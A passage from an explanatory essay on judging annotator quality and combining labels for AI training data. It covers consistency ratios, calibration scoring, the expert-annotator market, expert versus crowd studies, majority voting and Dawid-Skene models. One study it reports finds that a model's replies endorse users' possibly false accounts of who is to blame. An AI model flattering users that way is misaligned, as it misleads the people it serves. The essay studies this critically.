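| Annotator B | 2, 6 | 5, 5 | 4, 8 | 2.0 | 5.33 | 0.375 |

Annotator A gives different replies different grades, and she mostly gives the same grade when she grades a reply again. Annotator B's two grades for the same reply differ more than his average grades for different replies. Consistency alone would be a bad test, because an annotator who gave every reply a 5 would be perfectly consistent.

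The ratio uses no answer key, so it doesn't measure whether the grades are right. If a third annotator misread the scale and gave the best replies the lowest grades, as consistently as A, she would also score 37.5. An annotator who graded replies by their length could score even higher. A high ratio is therefore necessary for good judgement but doesn't prove it.

The evidence for the ratio is mixed. Weiss and Shanteau used it to distinguish experts from non-experts in two studies, and it correlates moderately with accuracy in tasks with known results, such as mental arithmetic and golf putting. But in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins had qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rate the danger of flying in various weather conditions. The three groups' ratios did not differ significantly, and flight experience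 made no difference. The pilots may have been no better at judging weather, or the geography students may have rated some obvious feature, such as cloud, very consistently without knowing what it meant for an aircraft.

One way to test annotators is to give them the same item twice and compare their answers. This requires no answer key, which is an advantage for questions of opinion. An eighty-year-old woman who finds a joke offensive in the morning and again in the afternoon passes, even though she disagrees with everyone else. Someone who clicks at random fails because their answers change. The repeated items have to be far enough apart that annotators don't remember their earlier answers.

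### Scored probability estimates

Roger Cooke's classical model tests how well experts judge their own uncertainty. Engineers and scientists have used it to estimate risks from nuclear plants, volcanoes and melting ice sheets. For each question, the expert gives three numbers that she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below (Colson and Cooke, 2018, *Expert Elicitation*). For example, a doctor estimating the percentage of patients in an unpublished trial who recovered within a week might answer 40, 60 and 85.

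Some of the questions are calibration questions, whose answers the testers know or soon will. Colson and Cooke want these to come from the expert's own field, and reject general-knowledge questions such as the population of Venice. On ten questions, a well-calibrated expert should expect one true value to fall outside her 5% to 95% range. If three do, she may have been unlucky, since there was a 7% chance of three or more. The chance of five or more is 0.2%.

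The full score also takes into account where the true values fall relative to the middle estimate. An expert's three numbers create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. The score starts from

D = 2N × Σ s ln(s / p)

where N is the number of questions, s is the share of true values that fell in an interval, p is the share that should have, and Σ means adding up the four intervals. D is 0 for a perfect match. The statistical accuracy score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance, which the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom gives approximately. If the ten true values fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 in the four intervals, the score is about 0.83. If they fall 3, 2, 2 and 3, because the expert's ranges were too narrow, it is about 0.002.

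An expert could score well on accuracy by giving very wide ranges, so the model multiplies that score by another that rewards narrow ones. Giving ranges that are too narrow doesn't help either, because the loss in accuracy outweighs the gain from narrowness. Colson and Cooke report that narrowness scores usually differ between experts by a factor of about three, while accuracy scores differ by several orders of magnitude.

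In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) collected results from 49 studies with 516 experts. Only 133 of the experts, about a quarter, scored above 5% for statistical accuracy. To test whether the differences between experts were luck, they shuffled the answers within each panel a thousand times to create imaginary experts. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies. So some experts really are better than others, although Cooke was evaluating his own method.

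Picking out the best expert is harder. One study of ice sheets tested 20 experts on 16 calibration questions. When Cooke and colleagues scored the experts on different sets of 13 of those questions, seven experts had no influence on the combined answer with some sets and determined it entirely with others.

The classical model doesn't suit most annotation work, because people choose a label and give no probabilities. But it could test an annotator who claims to know what other people think. For example, a moderator could estimate a range for the share of a newspaper's readers who would find each of ten comments offensive, along with a best guess, and the newspaper could then survey its readers to check the estimates.

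### The market for expert annotators

Much of this testing now takes place inside a large industry. An analyst at the data firm PitchBook valued it at $17 billion or more, according to Hadas Gold's February 2026 CNN report, *This doctor is training AI to do her job*. Gold interviewed annotators including Alice Chiao, a doctor who taught emergency medicine at Stanford and now grades medical answers for Mercor. Chiao asks a model questions based on cases from her practice, sometimes as a patient would and sometimes in medical jargon, and corrects answers that are misleading, alarmist or unsafe. Mercor's experts consult others in their field before writing the grading rubrics.

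Another common task, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* (September 2026), is to write a clinical case, legal question or mathematical problem hard enough to make a model fail and then correct the model's answer. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says the company has more than 100,000 professionals in its network and that AI developers want three to four times as many as it can supply. Mercor claims on its website to pay out over $4 million a day.

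The company advertises these hourly rates, according to Dagens PS for the first three groups and Mercor's own listing for the last:

| Profession | Advertised pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Doctors | $110–250 |
| Finance experts | $60–180 |
| Lawyers | $60–150 |
| Generalists | $50–60 |

Mercor puts average pay for AI trainers across the industry at $31 an hour. Mercor's advertised rates don't show what people earn in a month. Bianet interviewed a communications expert, identified as Victoria, who worked on a leading AI developer's project through a broker. The client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she earned nothing for tasks that ran over. The number of workers on the project tripled at about the same time. Her paid work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours in her last two weeks. She spent much of those two weeks refreshing the screen in case a task appeared.

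This is one person's account, but a time limit like that affects the data as well as the worker. A lawyer who has eight minutes to check whether a case exists, but needs twenty, will have to guess or skip the check. Her label will still look like a lawyer's considered opinion, because her qualification is on file. Victoria also said that rubrics kept changing and that team leaders rarely answered questions about them, which makes it hard to apply the client's standards consistently.

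Annotators may also be tempted to let a chatbot do the work. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* (January 2026) reports that Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to stop them using AI to assess AI. A company spokeswoman said that some had been caught doing so. Such software can't measure how carefully a contractor with a medical degree thought about her work, though it may show that she was at her desk.

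Gold's report also includes a case in which the experts were good but the result was disappointing. Mercor hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon*, a student humour magazine, to write jokes and rubrics that would make a model funnier. Foody said that people differ about what is funny, and that Mercor needed experts who understood humour in different places. A Lampoon writer knows a lot about one kind of joke but has no special evidence about what a whole population, such as the people of Lagos, finds funny.

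### Do experts answer differently from crowd workers?

Companies pay these rates because they expect experts to give better answers. In an influential early comparison from 2008, Rion Snow and colleagues had crowd workers repeat five language tasks that experts had already done. The results suggested that companies could often save money by using crowd workers instead. When the task was rating the emotions in a headline, the average of about four crowd workers' answers was as good as one expert's. But the five tasks mostly needed ordinary reading, at which the experts had only a small advantage.

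*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares crowd workers with screened experts on chatbot replies. It uses MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 preference pairs written by six models. Two crowd workers and two experts judged each pair on a five-point scale. Because two people often disagree, the main analysis covers only the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The experts and crowd workers gave different answers on 23.6% of these pairs, counting a tie as an answer, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

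It is unclear how much of this gap is due to expertise. Across the whole collection, the two experts judging a pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. Jha also examined another collection, MT-Bench, which compares two groups with some claim to be experts, the researchers who created it and the experts they recruited. On 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the groups gave different answers 30.5% of the time and chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time. They disagreed about as much as the experts and crowd workers in MultiPref. Jha doesn't report how often two separate pairs of crowd workers chose opposite winners. If they did so nearly as often as experts and crowd workers did, the experts' training would explain very little of the gap.

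Jha calls 9.2% a minimum, because people are more likely to be unanimous about easy pairs. But across all 10,461 pairs, the figure ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule for settling splits within a group.

Jha then had three AI models judge a sample of 2,500 pairs, showing them each pair of replies in both orders. On pairs where the order did not change the verdict, all three models agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. The planned main analysis also included pairs with unstable verdicts. There the gaps were 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of the three were no longer clearly different from zero. Swapping the order of the replies reversed the models' verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs, which is a much bigger problem than the lean towards the crowd. Jha suggests that the lean might come from training on crowd workers' preferences,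 but did not test this.

The evidence that training helps people notice things is clearer in emotional support. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-5.6's replies to people who were venting or asking for advice on Reddit. It distinguished between soothing the user, reframing the situation by offering another way to see it, and endorsing the user's own account of what happened and who is to blame. If the woman who lost her job writes that her manager was jealous of her, a reply such as "He clearly felt threatened by you" is warm, but it also endorses a theory that may be false.

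Chi and colleagues had two raters from a university counselling programme judge 60 replies. They also had 94 American adults without such training judge a larger set that included those 60, with about three people per reply. They counted a behaviour as present if both trained raters found it, then checked whether most of the lay raters had found it too.

| Behaviour | Agreement between trained raters (weighted kappa) | Reliability of a single lay rater (ICC) | Lay majority found it when present | Lay majority reported none when absent |
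|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 0.80 | 0.29 | 86% | 59% |
| Reframe | 0.69 | 0.27 | 67% | 80% |
| Endorse | 0.40 | 0.08 | 60% | 86% |

The lay raters missed 12 of the 30 cases of endorsement that both trained raters found. They also rated replies written as a friend and as a therapist about equally helpful, although the friend replies endorsed more and reframed less across the full set of about 9,000 replies. A developer who trained a model only on such ratings would have no reason to discourage endorsement.

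The 60% is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 42% to 75%. The standard behind it is also unreliable for endorsement, since the two trained raters agreed with each other only at a kappa of 0.40. The lay raters' average endorsement scores matched the trained raters' averages about equally well (0.41). Averaging removes some individual error, so this doesn't mean a lay rater is as good as a trained one, but it suggests that several lay raters together pick up part of what the training teaches.

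Two AI judges came closer to the trained raters on endorsement, at 0.63 and 0.65. This does not necessarily contradict Jha's finding that AI judges lean towards the crowd, because the judges had different tasks. Chi and colleagues' judges applied a detailed rubric based on psychological theory, while Jha's gave an overall preference. A judge that leans towards popular taste when choosing the better reply may still be good at spotting a behaviour that an expert has defined. Neither study shows that the experts' preferred replies were better for users. Chi and colleagues say that they measured what the replies contained and did not follow up with the people who read them.

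### When the expert scores lower than the model

GPQA, a 2023 set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, defines an expert unusually clearly, as someone who has or is working towards a doctorate in the relevant field. GPQA compared these experts with equally educated people from other fields, who could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. The experts answered 65% correctly and the outsiders 34%, when guessing would give 25%.

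Credentials therefore matter a good deal when the alternative is someone from another field. This fits Burgman's results, because nearly everyone in those workshops already worked in the field. A doctorate in chemistry is good evidence that someone knows more chemistry than a physicist, but it is poor evidence of which of two chemists is better. Credentialed experts can also make many mistakes, as GPQA's experts did when they got a third of the questions wrong.

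AI models now score much higher than experts on GPQA's hardest 198 questions. Doctorate holders whom OpenAI recruited in 2024 scored about 70%, while Google reported 94.3% for its Gemini 3.1 Pro model in February 2026. Suppose an expert and a model with these scores answer the same questions, and their mistakes are unrelated. The model will be right and the expert wrong on about 28% of questions, and the reverse will be true on about 4%. So when only one of them is right, it will be the model about seven times in eight. If the expert's answers were used as the gold labels, most of the model answers marked wrong would be correct.

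The people who write the questions make mistakes too. The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems written by professional mathematicians. In June 2026 it published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A wrong answer in the key lowers the score of a model that solves the problem correctly. It is also becoming difficult to write problems that are hard enough. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who trains models for Surge AI, writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then sees the latest ChatGPT solve them in half an hour, according to Dagens PS.

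A person can still be qualified to grade a model that outscores her, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. GPQA partly supports this, since its experts' accuracy rose from 65% to 74% when the researchers excluded clear mistakes that the experts recognised afterwards. A chemist reading the model's reasoning may notice a step that breaks a conservation law even if she could not have solved the problem herself. But a fluent argument may also mislead her, so she needs an independent check, such as a calculation, a reference work or a second expert who hasn't seen the model's answer.

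In that role, a disagreement between expert and model is a reason to look again before accepting either answer. Nakamura and colleagues similarly propose having several AI models label every text and sending people the texts on which the models disagree. That would save expert time but miss errors that all the models share, so a developer would also have to send the experts a random sample of the texts on which the models agree.

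None of this applies when an annotator's answer is evidence about herself or her community. A model may know more chemistry than any annotator, but its chemistry score doesn't show whether an 80-year-old woman is offended by the comment about voting.

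## Combining several answers when one of them is right

Suppose three pharmacists check whether the dose in a chatbot's reply is safe for a child. Two say it is and one says it isn't. At least one of them has made a mistake, and the developer needs a single label. The simplest solution is to take the majority vote, and a mathematical argument for doing so dates from the eighteenth century.

### The case for majority voting

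The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published his jury theorem in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its conditions in modern terms:

- There are two possible answers, and one of them is correct whatever the voters think.
- Every voter has the same probability of being right, and that probability is above 50%.
- The voters are right or wrong independently, so one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely.

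If all this holds, the majority becomes more reliable as the (odd) number of voters grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, give the formula. If each of N voters is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(N, h) × p^h × (1 − p)^(N − h)

Here h is the number of voters who are right, the sum runs from h = (N + 1)/2 to h = N, and C(N, h) is the number of ways to pick h voters out of N. If three annotators are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With five such annotators, the majority is right 83.7% of the time.

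| Accuracy of each annotator | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 22.9% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 93.8% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 99.3% |

The top row shows why the 50% condition matters. If annotators are wrong more often than right on some kind of question, adding annotators makes the majority answer less likely to be right.

### Giving better annotators more weight

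Real annotators are not equally good. Suppose an expert is right 95% of the time, two other annotators are each right 65% of the time, and each of the three has one vote. The majority is right when the expert and at least one of the others are right, or when the expert is wrong and both of the others are right. That happens 0.95 × (1 − 0.35²) + 0.05 × 0.65² = 85.5% of the time, so the developer has paid for two extra answers and got worse labels than the expert would have produced alone.

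A better rule follows from Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of the evidence under each possible answer into a probability for each answer. Say the expert calls a dose unsafe and the other two call it safe. If the dose is unsafe, the probability of getting these three answers is 0.95 × 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.116. If it is safe, the probability is 0.05 × 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.021. When safe and unsafe doses are equally common and the annotators make independent mistakes, the odds are therefore about 5.5 to 1 that the expert is right, which is a probability of about 85%. (It is a coincidence that this is so close to the 85.5% above. The 85% applies only to items on which both of the others contradict the expert.)

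Each annotator multiplies the odds by p / (1 − p) in favour of the answer they chose. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each annotator has a voting weight of

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

The expert's weight is ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94, and each of the others has a weight of 0.62. The other two add up to 1.24, so the expert's answer wins. Five annotators with that weight would have to agree to outvote her. Someone who is right half the time has a weight of 0, and someone who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so their "safe" counts as evidence for "unsafe".

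Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, showed that no rule does better than weighting each member's vote by the log odds that the member is right, provided the choices are independent and the two answers are equally likely beforehand. *Are Two Better than One* gives a simple test for groups of three: an equal vote beats following the best member if any two of the weights add up to more than the third. With accuracies of 80%, 70% and 70%, the two weaker members have a combined weight of 1.69, compared with 1.39 for the best member, and a majority vote is right 82.6% of the time, compared with 80% for the best member alone.

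The condition that both answers start out equally likely matters in practice. If only one dose in ten is unsafe, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the lone expert's warning raises the probability that the dose is unsafe to only 38%. A careful developer would still have someone check that dose, but could no longer assume that the expert was right.

These weights require knowing how accurate each annotator is. Gold questions are one way to measure this. Grofman and colleagues also report a theorem of Feld's for estimating accuracy without an answer key, by counting how often each person agrees with the majority. In the example above, the expert would agree with the majority of the three 86% of the time and each of the others 77% of the time. These rates rank the annotators correctly but understate the gap between them, showing 9 percentage points instead of 30, because a majority vote that includes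 two weak annotators is a poor standard.

### A model with a hidden right answer

The standard way to improve on this comes from medicine. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) wanted to estimate how often clinicians made mistakes in patients' records without knowing the true facts. Their latent-truth model assumes that every item has one true category, which nobody observes, and that each annotator reports it with their own pattern of errors.

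A table called a confusion matrix describes that pattern. It has a row for each true category, and each row gives the probabilities of the answers the annotator might give. A cautious pharmacist might have this one:

| | Says "unsafe" | Says "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Dose is unsafe | 95% | 5% |
| Dose is safe | 40% | 60% |

Her accuracy on safe doses is poor, but her answers are still useful. Her answer of "safe" multiplies the odds that the dose is safe by 0.60 / 0.05 = 12, while "unsafe" multiplies the odds that it is dangerous by only 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4. A single accuracy figure would not show this difference. The man in the earlier example who clicked "harmless" on every comment passed the gold questions, but the rows of his matrix are identical, so his answers don't change the odds.

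Dawid and Skene's method looks for the confusion matrices and category frequencies that make the observed answers most probable. In the notation of Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, the probability of all the answers, or likelihood, is

L = Π (over items) Σ (over categories k) π_k × Π (over annotators j) θ_j(k, y)

where π_k is the share of items that belong to category k, and θ_j(k, y) is the probability that annotator j gives answer y when the truth is k. For each item, the formula considers every possible truth in turn, works out how probable the annotators' answers would be, and adds up the results. It then multiplies across items.

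If we knew the true categories, we could work out the error rates by counting. If we knew the error rates, we could work out the probable categories with Bayes' rule, as with the lone expert. We know neither, so the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm starts from a guess, usually the majority vote, and alternates between two steps:

- The M-step takes the current labels as given and calculates each annotator's error rates and the frequency of each category.
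- The E-step takes those rates as given and calculates a new probability of each category for every item.

The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. Neither step lowers the likelihood, but the algorithm can stop at a solution that is not the best.

### One round on 1,692 chest X-rays

Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, give data small enough to follow by hand. Three experienced readers independently examined the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, and recorded whether each man had pleural thickening, a thickening of the lining around the lungs. There are eight possible combinations of answers:

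| Readers who reported thickening | Men | Majority vote | Probability of thickening after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,513 | No | 0.03% |
| 1 only | 23 | No | 10.5% |
| 2 only | 59 | No | 2.2% |
| 3 only | 21 | No | 10.4% |
| 1 and 2 | 12 | Yes | 90.3% |
| 1 and 3 | 19 | Yes | 97.9% |
| 2 and 3 | 11 | Yes | 90.2% |
| All three | 34 | Yes | 99.97% |

We start with the majority vote, which labels 76 men as having thickening and 1,616 as not having it. In the M-step, we compare each reader with those labels. Reader 1 missed 11 of the 76 cases (14.5%) and raised 23 false alarms among the 1,616 other men (1.42%). Reader 2 missed 25% of the cases and raised false alarms for 3.7% of the other men. Reader 3's rates are 15.8% and 1.3%. The estimated frequency of thickening is 76 / 1,692, or 4.5%.

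In the E-step, we use these rates to estimate the probability that each man has thickening. For example, only reader 1 reported thickening in 23 of the men. If one of these men has it, reader 1 was right and the other two missed it, which has a probability of 0.045 × 0.855 × 0.25 × 0.158 = 0.0015. If he doesn't, reader 1 raised a false alarm and the others were right, which has a probability of 0.955 × 0.0142 × 0.963 × 0.987 = 0.0129. The probability that he has thickening is therefore 0.0015 / (0.0015 + 0.0129), or about 10.5%. The same calculation gives 2.2% for a man whom only reader 2 picked out, because reader 2 raises more false alarms, while a majority vote treats both men the same.

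The next M-step uses these probabilities to count each man as a fraction of a case. The expected number of cases rises from 76 to 79.7, and reader 1's estimated miss rate rises from 14.5% to 17.4%. The majority vote made all three readers look more accurate than they were, because each reader's own vote helped set the standard for judging that reader.

In Walter and Irwig's final estimates, the three readers missed 23.5%, 35.6% and 25.1% of the cases of thickening, and 5.4% of the men had it. The miss rates are rough, with standard errors between 11 and 17 percentage points, because so few men in the sample had the condition.

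In this case, the model doesn't overturn the majority's verdict on anyone, but it can when the annotators differ more. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which 20% of items belong to category 1 and 80% to category 2. Two annotators choose category 1 for an item, and a third chooses category 2. The first two mistake category 2 for category 1 in 40% and 30% of cases, while the third correctly identifies 80% of category 2 items and 90% of category 1 items. The probability that the majority is right is then only 11%.

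### How much data the model needs

The number of annotators determines what the model can estimate. With two possible answers, each annotator has two error rates, and the frequency of the categories adds one more unknown. Walter and Irwig compare this with the amount of information in the answers:

| Annotators per item | Unknowns | Independent facts in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
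| 4 | 9 | 15 |

Two annotators are too few unless the developer assumes values for some of the error rates. Three are just enough to estimate all the model's parameters, but testing whether the model fits requires more.

More categories require much more data. With a four-point scale, each annotator's confusion matrix contains 12 separate error rates. Dawid and Skene had five anaesthetists rate patients' fitness for surgery on such a scale, which meant estimating 60 error rates. Walter and Irwig warn that estimates of so many will probably be unstable.

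Pullin and colleagues also point out that, with small samples, the EM algorithm often estimates error rates of exactly 0% or 100%. An annotator who gets five out of five items right is given an error rate of 0% and therefore an infinite voting weight. Their software avoids this by starting with a mild assumption about every annotator, roughly equivalent to having already seen eight answers per category, 60% of them correct. Five correct answers then raise her estimated accuracy to about 75%.

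### Learning from the items as well

Dawid and Skene's model uses only the answers people gave about an item. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2009), in *Supervised Learning from Multiple Experts*, also used the item itself. They wanted to train a program to recognise cancer in medical images. Only a biopsy gives a certain answer, and hospitals usually have several radiologists' opinions instead. Their algorithm trains the program and estimates the radiologists' error rates together. In each round, it retrains the program on the current probability that each image shows cancer, then updates those probabilities by combining the program's predictions with the radiologists' answers. The program's prediction replaces the overall frequency of cancer as the starting probability for each image, so a suspicious-looking lesion starts with a higher probability than a smooth one.

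Raykar and colleagues tested this on images with known biopsy results. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the program scores a randomly chosen malignant lesion higher than a randomly chosen benign one.

| Labels used to train the program | 2,115 mammogram regions, five simulated radiologists | 75 breast MRI lesions, four real radiologists |
|---|---|---|
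| Biopsy results | 0.915 | 0.909 |
| Raykar and colleagues' method | 0.913 | 0.879 |
| Majority vote | 0.882 | 0.828 |

The strong mammogram result comes from the same images used for training, and the simulated radiologists made independent mistakes at fixed rates, matching the model's assumptions. The MRI comparison is a fairer test because the radiologists were real and the program scored each lesion after training on the other 74. The method recovered a little over half of the loss from using majority votes, though with only 75 lesions that estimate could easily be off. The estimated labels were hardly better than the majority's, with an AUC of 0.944 against 0.937.

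### Trained students and modelled crowds

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) compared the latent-truth model with the conventional way of building a dataset. The task was to decide which dictionary sense a word had in a sentence, for 45 words with about 1,000 sentences each. In the conventional project, college students trained together on each word, and a single student then labelled most of the sentences. To measure agreement, the researchers had several students label a sample of 100 sentences per word. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.02 for "normal" to 0.85 for "late", and was below 0.50 for about half the words.

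For the new version, the researchers collected 20 to 25 answers per sentence from 228 untrained crowd workers and combined them with Dawid and Skene's model. For 42 of the 45 words, the model assigned a probability above 0.99 to the chosen sense in at least 80% of the sentences. Each finished label cost $0.33, compared with $0.70 in the conventional project. Passonneau and Carpenter also estimated how much one answer reduces the uncertainty about a label, and found no evidence that a student's answer reduced it more than a crowd worker's.

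Passonneau and Carpenter conclude that the crowd's labels are at least as good as the students' and cheaper. The saving is clear, and so is the benefit of having a probability for each label, since a developer can give less weight to the doubtful ones. The claim about quality is weaker because there was no independent answer key. The high probabilities come from the model and are only as reliable as its assumptions. They chose to leave the difficulty of individual sentences out of the model, though they say including it would have been more realistic and made the estimates less certain.

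In 19% of cases for the verb "meet", a student chose the sense "fill or meet a want or need" while the crowd's most common choice was "satisfy a condition or restriction". The dictionary's editors later removed the crowd's preferred sense. If the two senses were never properly distinct, neither choice was a mistake, but a model that assumes one true sense per sentence would still pick one and count the other as an error.

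### Errors that annotators share

Condorcet's theorem, the log-odds weights and Dawid and Skene's model all assume that, given the correct answer, annotators make their mistakes independently. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who never communicate can still make the same mistakes because they have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same methods. Five annotators could all get a dose wrong, for example, because they looked it up in the same outdated table or secretly pasted the question into the same chatbot.

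A model that assumes annotators make errors independently is overconfident when they share errors. Suppose five annotators, each right 80% of the time, all call a dose safe. If they worked independently and both answers were equally likely to begin with, the odds that they are right are 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. If they all copied from one source that is right 80% of the time, their five answers amount to one, and the probability is 80%.

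Difficult items have a similar effect. Suppose annotators are right 80% of the time on easy items, which make up four-fifths of a dataset, and 30% of the time on misleading ones, which make up the rest. Their overall accuracy is 70%, as in the first example, but a majority of five is right only 78.6% of the time, not 83.7%. Adding more annotators never raises this figure above 81%. With very large groups it settles at 80%, because the majority is almost always right about the easy items and almost always wrong about the misleading ones.

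The model can also misjudge annotators' skill when some of them share errors. Walter and Irwig note that agreement makes those annotators look more accurate than they are, and makes a colleague who doesn't share the errors look less skilled. The X-ray readers may be an example. Reader 2 appears to be the worst of the three, but Walter and Irwig say he may have used different diagnostic criteria, and that the results are also consistent with readers 1 and 3 making the same mistakes.

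With four or more annotators, developers can test for shared errors by checking whether certain combinations of answers occur more often than the model predicts. Walter and Irwig warn that this test can easily miss a problem, and that a mismatch may have other causes.

### When the annotators hold two opposed views

Questions of opinion break the model in a more basic way. Suppose 100 annotators judge whether each of 100 newspaper comments is offensive. They all agree that 50 are harmless and 30 are offensive. The other 20 are jokes about old people, which 60 annotators find harmless and 40 find offensive. Everyone has thought about it, and would give the same answers next week. Here is what the EM algorithm does with their answers:

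1. The majority vote labels the 20 jokes harmless, so there are 70 harmless comments and 30 offensive ones.
2. In the M-step, the group of 60 matches these labels every time and gets an error rate of zero. The group of 40 has called 20 of the 70 harmless comments offensive, which gives each of its members an error rate of 29% on harmless comments.
3. In the E-step, the probability that each joke is harmless comes out as 100%, because 60 apparently perfect annotators have said so.
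4. The labels are the same as before, so the algorithm stops.

The algorithm assigns the labels with certainty and rates 40 of the annotators as unreliable. But this reasoning is circular, since the 40 look unreliable only because the labels came from the 60. If we start the algorithm from the smaller group's answers instead, the 40 appear perfect and the 60 appear to miss 20 of 50 offensive comments. The E-step then labels the jokes offensive again, so the algorithm also converges on these labels.

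The first solution has a higher likelihood only because of the sizes of the groups. If the jokes are harmless, 40 × 20 = 800 answers are wrong. If they are offensive, 60 × 20 = 1,200 are wrong. The model treats each wrong answer as an independent error, so the solution with fewer errors is more likely. If the company had recruited 60 people who dislike the jokes and 40 who don't mind them, the model would have labeled the same 20 jokes offensive.

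Assuming in advance that annotators are better than chance doesn't solve this. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, part of the guide to the statistical programming language Stan, advises users to build in that assumption, and some assumption of this kind is necessary even for factual questions. If every annotator always gave the opposite of the true answer, the table would look exactly like one from perfect annotators with the two categories swapped. Passonneau and Carpenter acknowledge that the model can't separate truth from lies when too many people answer this way. It is usually reasonable to assume that most people don't answer factual questions this way, but "better than chance" has no meaning for the jokes until someone has decided whose view counts as correct.

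A careful analyst could notice that something was wrong. If the 40 were making independent mistakes, their "offensive" votes would be scattered over all 70 supposedly harmless comments, with about 11 on each. In fact, each joke has 40 such votes and the other 50 comments have none. This shows that there are two groups, but three explanations fit the table equally well:

- The jokes are harmless, and the 40 share a mistake.
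- The jokes are offensive, and the 60 share a mistake.
- The two groups have different standards, and neither has made a mistake.

All three explanations predict the same votes on every comment, so choosing between them takes information from outside the table. Collecting more answers from the same kinds of people would only repeat the pattern, and asking the same people again would only show that both groups are consistent. If the question were about a dose, a pharmacist could check a reliable reference to see which group was wrong. For the jokes, the developer could ask the annotators for their reasons, which might reveal that some had misread a comment or misunderstood the instructions.

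If the annotators understood the jokes and disagree about whether they are offensive, there is no single correct answer for the model to find. The company asked what people find offensive, and the result is a 60% to 40% split.

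## How many answers to collect for each item

A developer who wants to know whether a dose is safe needs only enough answers that an occasional mistake won't change the majority answer. One answer per item is often enough to find out which of two models is better, if there are many items. But to find out how readers divide over a joke about old people, the developer has to ask nearly a hundred of them about that joke.

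### Finding the right answer

When an item has a correct answer and Condorcet's conditions hold, the first few extra answers bring most of the benefit. The size of that benefit depends on how accurate the annotators are. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, point out that if each annotator is right 90% of the time, using more than three adds little, because the majority of three is already right 97% of the time. If each is right 70% of the time, going from one answer to three raises the label's accuracy by 8 percentage points. Passonneau and Carpenter collected 20 to 25 answers per sentence, but say that their latent-truth model does not need so many.

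### Comparing two models with 3,000 answers

Suppose a developer can pay for 3,000 answers from annotators who are right 80% of the time. The developer could collect one answer for each of 3,000 comments, or three answers for each of 1,000 comments. The second plan produces more accurate labels but covers a third as many comments.

Dorner and Hardt (2024) show in *Don't Label Twice* that labeling more comments once each is better than using majority labels on fewer comments for finding which of two binary classifiers (models that choose between two labels) is more accurate. Suppose one classifier is right 80% of the time and the other 78%, and their mistakes are unrelated. The better classifier gets the higher score about 87% of the time on 3,000 comments with one label each, and about 80% of the time on 1,000 comments with majority labels.

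The reason is that extra comments reduce the random error by a larger factor than better labels increase the better classifier's expected lead. If annotators are right with probability q, taking the majority of three multiplies the expected lead per comment by 1 + 2q(1 − q). This factor is 1.32 for annotators who are right 80% of the time, and it can't exceed 1.5. Tripling the number of comments divides the random error in the average lead by √3, or about 1.73. This comparison is approximate, but Dorner and Hardt prove the result for large budgets. For small budgets, a numerical search over more than four billion combinations of values found no exception.

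The result depends on several assumptions:

- The correct label is the one that most of the annotator pool would give, and each answer is an independent draw from that pool.
- New items cost nothing beyond the price of labelling them.
- Labels are at least as accurate on items that only the better classifier gets right as on items that only the worse one gets right, and their accuracy does not vary from item to item in a way that favours majority labels.

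The second assumption fails when items are expensive to obtain. If obtaining a comment costs three times as much as labeling it once, 3,000 comments with one label each cost the same as 2,000 comments with three labels each. In the example, the second option then identifies the better classifier slightly more often than the first, about 89% of the time. For a clinical case that a doctor has to write, the gap between the cost of the item and the cost of a label could be much larger.

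The third can fail if the worse classifier learned from the same crowd workers and copies their mistakes. Suppose the better classifier is right on 55% of the comments where the two disagree, and the labels are right 70% of the time on those comments and 90% of the time on the other disagreements. Single labels then agree with the better classifier on only 43% of the disagreements, so adding more comments makes it more likely that the worse classifier ranks higher. With the majority of 13 answers, the figure rises to 52%.

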